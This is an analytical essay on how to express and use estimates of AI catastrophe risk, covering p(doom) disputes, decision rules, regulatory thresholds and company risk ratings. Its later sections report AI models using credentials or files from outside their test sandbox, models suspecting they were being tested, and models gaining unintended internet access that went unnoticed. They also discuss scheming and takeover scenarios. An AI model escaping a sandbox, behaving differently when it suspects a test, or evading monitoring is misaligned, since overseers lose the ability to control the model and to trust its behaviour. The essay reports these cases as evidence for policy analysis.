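Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice includes a bet of this kind. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their advice is sensible if such an AI is unlikely or far off. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the expectations behind it, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first aligning its goals with human goals.

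Grace's point holds despite the criticism, but a government can accept it without adopting the survey's 5%. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and thinks more careful analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only combined figures.

### What numbers add to words

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers end up using words that are even less clear. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers differed widely. A policymaker who hears that a risk is "negligible" can't tell whether the speaker means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Hickman was giving her own views, but she had a professional interest in the subject, as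 she was a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus and had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute.

People misunderstand numbers too, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out in their essay. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But people noticed the misunderstanding only because Khan gave a number. If she had said only that she was optimistic, they would have assumed she meant a much lower probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a number to explain what they mean. They say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%.

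Numbers also let people check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, as an error in Hickman's reply illustrates. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million. The skeptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 if that attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies an overall risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's figure. Nobody could have found the mistake if the skeptic had only said "not very worried, but more so after a cyberattack".

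Karger favors publishing forecasts mainly because they give everyone a common point of reference. In congressional hearings, he says, speakers tend to assume that the risk is big enough to matter without saying how big they think it is. If they know what experts and superforecasters believe, they can say whether they are more or less worried, and why. He compares these forecasts to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expectations of inflation and economic growth since the 1960s.

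Changes in a forecast can also be useful. Hickman reports that on December 15, 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by January 28 and 70% by February 11. Al Jazeera ran an article on February 9 saying that Russia would not invade, but the invasion began on February 24.

The comparisons with inflation and Ukraine support publishing p(doom) more strongly than they support tracking it. New inflation figures arrive every month, and forecasters could follow Russian troop movements week by week. Estimates of AI catastrophe can move for reasons that have little to do with the danger. For example, AI researchers' median answer doubled after 2023 although the mean barely changed. A shared figure can help people see where they disagree even if it is inaccurate, but an inaccurate figure is a poor basis for choosing a policy. Karger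 himself says that officials have trouble relying on an unexplained number from people recruited online.

### Objections from people who expect a catastrophe

Some people who think that AI will probably kill everyone also dislike p(doom) figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky urges people to stop exchanging them, saying that they function socially like astrological signs. He points out that a useful estimate would depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI works. He adds that most people lack the practice needed to give a meaningful number, and that forcing a vague intuition into a figure may distort it.

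He would rather ask people what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Other participants in the discussion found this question harder to answer than the one it replaces, because it doesn't specify who would carry out the policy and few policies would reduce the risk to zero. One compared it with asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. Another said that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover needs rough probabilities for particular situations, such as one in which AI systems are scheming and a responsible company has a three-year lead.

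Yudkowsky's first two objections are therefore reasons to give more probabilities and state their assumptions, rather than to give none. His worry about distorted intuitions is harder to assess, because he offers no evidence for it in the thread. One participant countered that having several numbers lets people check them for consistency.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that p(doom) has become a badge of identity, so the complaint comes from both sides. A participant in the same discussion had seen people advise ignoring anyone whose figure was too far from their own. If people pick a number to show which group they belong to, a survey of that group partly measures loyalty. Neel Nanda put the risk of extinction at 10% or more in his interview with Palisade, but he has also refused to give a figure. He said he wasn't confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes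 them seem more important than they are.

p(doom) leaves the event and the deadline unclear. It can also encourage fatalism, because it presents the future as outside people's control. If a minister says there is a 90% chance that rival countries won't slow down AI development, those countries may conclude that hers won't either, and so decide not to slow down themselves. A low figure can also mislead if it assumes that governments will take precautions and an official then cites it as a reason not to take them.

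One reply is that a forecast can account for the forecaster's own efforts, and that a typical person could change the risk by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point. This is fair for most individuals, who can talk about p(doom) much as they would about an election, but not for a government or a leading AI company, whose decisions make up a large part of what it would be forecasting.

### Whether policy disagreements come down to the number

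The host of Doom Debates, an online interview show, asks every guest for a p(doom). He defends the practice by pointing out that more than a third of his guests give a figure outside the range of 10% to 90%, or reject the question. He agrees that if everyone's answer were within that range, arguing over whether it should be 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. In a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%. The host thinks this difference largely explains why they favor different policies.

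When two interview guests give very different probabilities of AI catastrophe, the gap may explain much of their disagreement about policy, because a gap that large would change the best choice in almost any cost-benefit calculation. But people may also choose a number to fit the policy they already prefer. An interviewer could test this by asking each guest what they would recommend if they came to accept the other's figure. Smaller gaps often don't change the best choice, as one of the skeptics in the 2023 debate project pointed out.

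*In partial defence of p(doom)*, whose author gives a figure of about 80%, defends asking people for their p(doom) mainly as a way to start a conversation. If an employee of an AI company answers 80%, the author can move straight on to what the employee should do about it. If the answer is below 1%, the author assumes that the employee probably doesn't know the arguments. But the skeptics in the 2023 project spent weeks on the arguments and most still ended far below 1%, so a low figure doesn't reliably show that someone doesn't know them. The author accepts that the answer to "why?" is more informative than the figure, and doesn't think the term "p(doom)" is particularly worth spreading.

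### Common ground

Critics and defenders agree that a probability should not be accepted on its own and that forecasters should explain how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament for publishing participants' reasoning, even though they reject its figures as a basis for policy. Yudkowsky and several of those who disagree with him about p(doom) want people to state their assumptions about how humanity will respond.

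Both sides also value near-term forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects, because a good record on such questions is evidence that a forecaster will do well on similar ones. They warn that the questions must measure something important. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, on a question that defined this by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. Hickman suggests paying less attention to people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress.

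Some measures don't require anyone to settle on a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor support early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, and think people with very different views of the danger could support them too. But restrictions on building or releasing powerful AI could be reasonable at a risk of 20% and excessive at 0.01%, so anyone who supports or opposes them needs at least a rough idea of which figure is closer to the truth.

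## Planning with ranges, thresholds and scenarios

A planner who doesn't trust any single probability can still compare policies. Suppose she believes only that building advanced AI now carries a risk of catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%. The table uses the earlier choice between building, delaying and never building. Success is worth 100 points and a catastrophe −900, while delaying subtracts 2 points and cuts the risk by a tenth. A policy's regret is how many fewer points it gets than the best policy at the same level of risk.

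| Policy | 0.1% risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 99 | 50 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Delay, then build | 97.1 | 53 | −82 | −82 | 82 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

If the planner treated the three levels of risk as equally likely, she would choose the delay, which averages 22.7 points compared with 16.3 for building now. But those weights imply an overall risk of about 8.4%, so a planner with grounds for using them would have a single estimate rather than a range.

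### Holding a range instead of a number

With imprecise probabilities, a planner represents her belief by a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.1% to 20%. She can then reject any policy if a single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. For example, she would reject a delay that lost 2 points and made AI no safer, because building now would be better at every probability. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* contrasts three decision rules that all reject such policies. If the set contains only one probability, all three become the ordinary rule of choosing the highest expected value.

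The E-admissibility rule keeps only policies that are best for at least one probability in the set. Building now is still best below 2%, the delay is best from there up to about 10.9%, and never building is best above that, so the rule keeps all three.

Maximality is more permissive than E-admissibility. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains that, under maximality, a planner prefers one policy to another only if it is better under every probability in her set, and she may choose any policy unless she prefers another to it. Suppose the government could allow a weaker AI that was half as valuable and half as risky. This policy would score about 50 points at a risk of 0.1%, 26 at 5% and −45 at 20%. E-admissibility excludes it because it is never the best option: building now or delaying beats it when the risk is low, and never building beats it when the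 risk is high. Maximality permits it because no single alternative beats it across the whole range.

Neither rule determines which of the surviving policies the planner should choose. She could start building this year and cancel the project next year, after spending the money, and the rules would permit both choices. The wider the range, the fewer policies the rules reject. With estimates as far apart as those in the 2022 tournament, they would reject little except plainly wasteful policies.

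### Worst cases, regrets and robust plans

Other rules do select a policy. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) includes one called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) in its comparison. The planner finds each policy's lowest expected value across the range and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. In the table, that policy is never building, whose lowest expected value is 0 points, compared with −82 and −100 for the others. Γ-maximin is less extreme than the maximin rule that Tokson recommended, which ranks policies by their worst outcome regardless of its probability. With these numbers, Tokson's rule would forbid building even if everyone agreed that the risk was 0.1%.

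Under Γ-maximin, whoever sets the top of the range still determines the choice. If the planner lowered the top from 20% to 10%, the delay would have the best worst case, at 8 points. People would argue about the highest probability worth considering instead of the right probability, and they are no more likely to agree on it.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also counts the loss from being too cautious. The planner chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the most it could fall short of the best policy. Never building could forgo 99 points if AI turned out to be safe, while delaying could lose at most 82, so she delays. This choice is fragile too, because raising the top of the range to 22% would switch it to never building.

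A stranger problem is that adding a policy nobody would choose can change which policy wins. Suppose the government could also run a worldwide inspection program to shut down AI projects. It would be worth 20 points at a 20% risk, but −40 at 5% and −60 at 0.1%, where it would hold back safe technology. Its maximum regret of 159 rules it out. But its 20 points would be the best score at a 20% risk, which increases every other policy's regret there. The delay's maximum regret rises to 102, and never building wins with 99. If the weaker AI were added to the original three policies instead, it would win with a maximum regret of about 50, even though it isn't the best policy at any level of risk.

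Robust decision making, a method from the research organization RAND, starts with the planner deciding what performance is acceptable, for instance coming within 10 points of the best policy. She then looks for the conditions under which each policy fails to meet that standard. The policy of building now fails if the risk is above 11%, the delay fails above 12%, and never building fails below 9.8%. She still doesn't know the risk, but she has learned that the choice depends almost entirely on whether it is above or below roughly 11%.

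The planner could improve the policy by delaying, studying the problem, and building only if the risk turned out to be below 11%. If the study always gave the right answer, this policy would score 97.1 at a risk of 0.1%, 53 at 5% and −2 at 20%, where the government would lose 2 points to the delay and then not build. Its maximum regret would be only 2 points, much lower than that of any policy in the table, but most of this improvement depends on the study's accuracy. If researchers recognized a 20% risk only half the time, the policy's expected value at that risk would be −42. The forecasters who searched for questions that would settle their disagreement by 2030 found none that came close, so a planner shouldn't assume that she will know the answer after waiting a year or two.

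### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

Taken strictly, the recommendation makes the choice depend only on the bottom of the range, just as Γ-maximin often makes it depend only on the top. The delay fails the test because it is 1.9 points worse than building now at a 0.1% risk, even though it would be 3 points better at a 5% risk and 18 points better at 20%. Rejecting it makes sense for someone who is almost sure that the risk is below 2%, or who thinks, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restricting AI would make it more dangerous. Someone who has no idea where the risk lies has no reason to reject the delay because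 of the lowest estimate alone.

Many useful policies pass this test. Suppose compulsory accident reporting has drawbacks worth 0.1 points, prevents ordinary accidents that would do 0.5 points of harm, and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1% of its value (from 20% to 19.8%, for example). A government that is going to build now gains about 0.4 points from the policy if the risk is 0.1%, and 2.4 points if it is 20%. The policy therefore satisfies both Narayanan and Kapoor and the reader who replied to them. But a policy that helps at every level of risk can still be far from enough at the higher ones. At a 20% risk, accident reporting only raises the value of building now from −100 to −97.6 points, while never building is worth 0.

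The government should therefore adopt such policies without waiting for agreement about the risk. It will still have to decide whether to do more, and the policies help most with that decision if they also produce evidence, as accident reports might.

### Acceptable risk in nuclear power and aviation

Some regulators state in advance how much risk they will accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, adopted in 1986, allow reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, which made the limit about 5 in 10 million. For everyday use, the commission has a benchmark that engineers can check more easily, which is that a reactor should suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

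Aviation regulators used the accident record to set a limit for catastrophic failures. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. To make sure new designs did no worse, regulators allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that about a hundred different failures could destroy an aircraft, so they allowed each one to occur once per billion flight hours.

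Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they can test parts, count failures and combine the results. They can also check their estimates against experience. Five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which suggests that the world's reactors as a group have not met the American benchmark.

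Advanced AI would fail the nuclear standard on almost anyone's estimate. The superforecasters, the most skeptical large group of forecasters, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. That is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, nearly a hundred times the limit of 5 in 10 million, so a regulator who applied the standard would have to forbid advanced AI even if she accepted their estimate. If she thinks AI offers much larger benefits than a power plant, she has a good reason to accept more risk, but she has to say how much more. The imaginary regulator in Gan's paper on development deadlines tolerated about a 1% risk of losing control each month, or about 11% a year. That is more than a thousand times the yearly risk of core damage allowed by the American benchmark.

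### Why AI companies set thresholds for capabilities

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. A capability threshold specifies something an AI model could do, such as help a novice make a known weapon, and commits the developer to extra safety measures before a model can do it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers can evaluate a model's capabilities more easily than its risk, and suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

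Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. It expects ten groups a year to try, each with a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards. On average, 0.1 groups a year would get through, so the company can release the model only if the model's help gives such a group at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If a hundred groups would try, the limit falls to 1 in 10,000. The company can test how far novices get with the model's help, but it can't count the groups that would try, so the limit still depends heavily on a guess.

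*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common kind in the companies' safety frameworks. It also recommends that any risk threshold be specific enough for different evaluators with the same information to reach the same conclusion. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines two levels, "High" and "Critical", by what a model could help someone do. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels".

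Governments have mostly done the same. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to define tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the size of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

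Evaluators can disagree about capability thresholds too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. METR couldn't say for certain whether they had, even with access to a private version of the report and a great deal of other unpublished data, so outsiders have little chance of doing so.

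Companies can also change their thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's new threshold for novel biological weapons considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and he worries that this ignores other routes. If any leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to be cautious about a model that seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes Anthropic's current policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Being able to change a threshold is useful when the original was badly chosen, but a threshold that a company can change under pressure to release a product doesn't constrain it much.

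Capability thresholds also fit misuse better than misalignment. A criminal's chance of making a weapon with a model's help depends largely on what the model can do. The danger from a misaligned model also depends on what it would try to do, which capability tests can't measure.

### What "low" and "high" mean

Anthropic rates misalignment risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of sabotage by the company's AI models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". The rating for new chemical or biological weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report's summary gives no numbers for these ratings, but concludes that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test for society. A reader can't check that conclusion without knowing whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

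A rating can also leave unclear how well the evidence supports it. In its earlier review of this report, METR (May 2026) accepted the "very low" rating for automated research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report came out. METR would probably have disagreed with the same rating based on the report's evidence alone.

A company can also change its risk rating because it has become less sure of its assessment. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. This is reasonable, because the chance that an assessment is wrong can account for most of a small risk. But readers can't tell from a single word how much of the risk comes from known problems and how much from doubts about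 the assessment.

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations from its new Mythos 5.2 model as "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was also rated "low", so the ratings don't reflect this roughly sevenfold drop. The drop may overstate the improvement, because the new model more often suspected that it was being tested.

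The same month, Paul Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because the company was rating one model, while Christiano was talking about every model that anyone might build in that time. If developers released 40 powerful models in three years, each with an independent 0.25% chance of leading to a takeover, a company could fairly call each risk low. But the chance that at least one model leads to a takeover would be about 9.5%. What people call "high" also depends on the event, so a 10% chance that a plane will crash is extremely high even though the same chance of rain is low.

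American intelligence analysts had disagreed about such words before Heuer questioned the NATO officers. In 1951, they called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the assessment, later asked his colleagues what probability they had meant. Although they had all agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Publishing definitions of probability words does not ensure that readers follow them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports. Readers generally took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean one well above 10%, even when they could consult the definitions. Their interpretations were closer to the intended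 meaning when the sentences included the numbers.

The standard scales are also too coarse for AI catastrophe. US intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5 to 20%, a range in which the best policy in the table changes from delaying to never building. The IPCC uses it for 0 to 10%, which includes some probabilities that favor building now and others that favor delaying. A company could mostly solve this problem by printing a range beside each rating, such as "low (0.01% to 0.1% a year)", so that readers would know what it was claiming, even though the range might be wrong.

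Ratings in words become still harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its overall rating with claims that some kinds of misalignment are "unlikely" or "very unlikely" and that the company would be "likely" or "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. If three things must all go wrong and each is "unlikely", the combined risk is 0.8% for a reader who takes the word to mean 20%, which is 64 times the 0.0125% for a reader who takes it to mean 5%.

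The claims also depend on one another. According to the report, Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from misalignment that was widespread in a model but unknown to the company. Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that had already escaped the company's checks would be more likely to escape its safeguards too. He also points out that models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company noticed only in a later review. This is fair evidence against relying on the company's monitoring, though the monitoring may have improved since then.

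### Planning for scenarios

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends using forecasts mainly to construct scenarios. It compares AI with a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001. Defense planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on a probability, even if they consider them improbable. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need more preparation.

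Planners could describe a future in which AI advances so fast that governments have only months to respond, and ask what they would wish they had done beforehand. They might discover that nobody has the authority to order a data center to shut down, or that the agency in charge has no staff able to evaluate a dangerous model. They can fix such problems without settling whether the scenario's probability is 2% or 40%. The review also argues that preparing for difficult futures often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. That is true of trained staff and secure communications, but less so of an emergency power to seize computers, which a government could abuse even if AI turned out to be harmless.

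The review recommends that plans include triggers, which are observable events that would make planners reconsider. Its examples are AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to abandon plans that assume slow progress. Governments would find the second trigger hard to observe because companies hold the relevant data, and the dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggests that people would also argue about whether it had happened. Different policies can also wait for different evidence. For example, governments can respond to job losses as they appear in the economy, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do.

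The review also calls for forecasts that are conditional on policies or investments, so that officials can see what difference their choices would make. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress are a step in this direction, but they are conditional on what AI developers achieve, not on what a government does.

Scenarios can mislead because a detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Choosing "plausible" scenarios also requires a rough judgment of probability, since planners have to exclude events such as an alien invasion while keeping events such as a war over Taiwan.

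Dividing a budget between possible futures implies probabilities for them, even if nobody has stated any. Suppose an agency has $100 million to prepare for two possible futures, one with rapid AI progress and one with slow progress. Suppose also that preparations for one future are useless in the other, both futures are equally important, and each doubling of the money spent on a future adds the same benefit if that future arrives. The agency should then divide the money in proportion to the probabilities. If it thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, it should spend $30 million on that future and $70 million on the other. If it spends only $10 million on rapid progress, it is acting as if rapid progress had a 10% chance.

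In this example, the agency doesn't need a precise probability. If the true chance of rapid progress is 30%, splitting the money equally brings as much benefit as dividing $92 million perfectly. If the true chance is 1%, an equal split brings only as much benefit as dividing $53 million perfectly. The worst mistake is to dismiss a future that is quite likely. If the agency spends $1 million on rapid progress when the true chance is 50%, it gets no more benefit than it could have had from $20 million divided perfectly.
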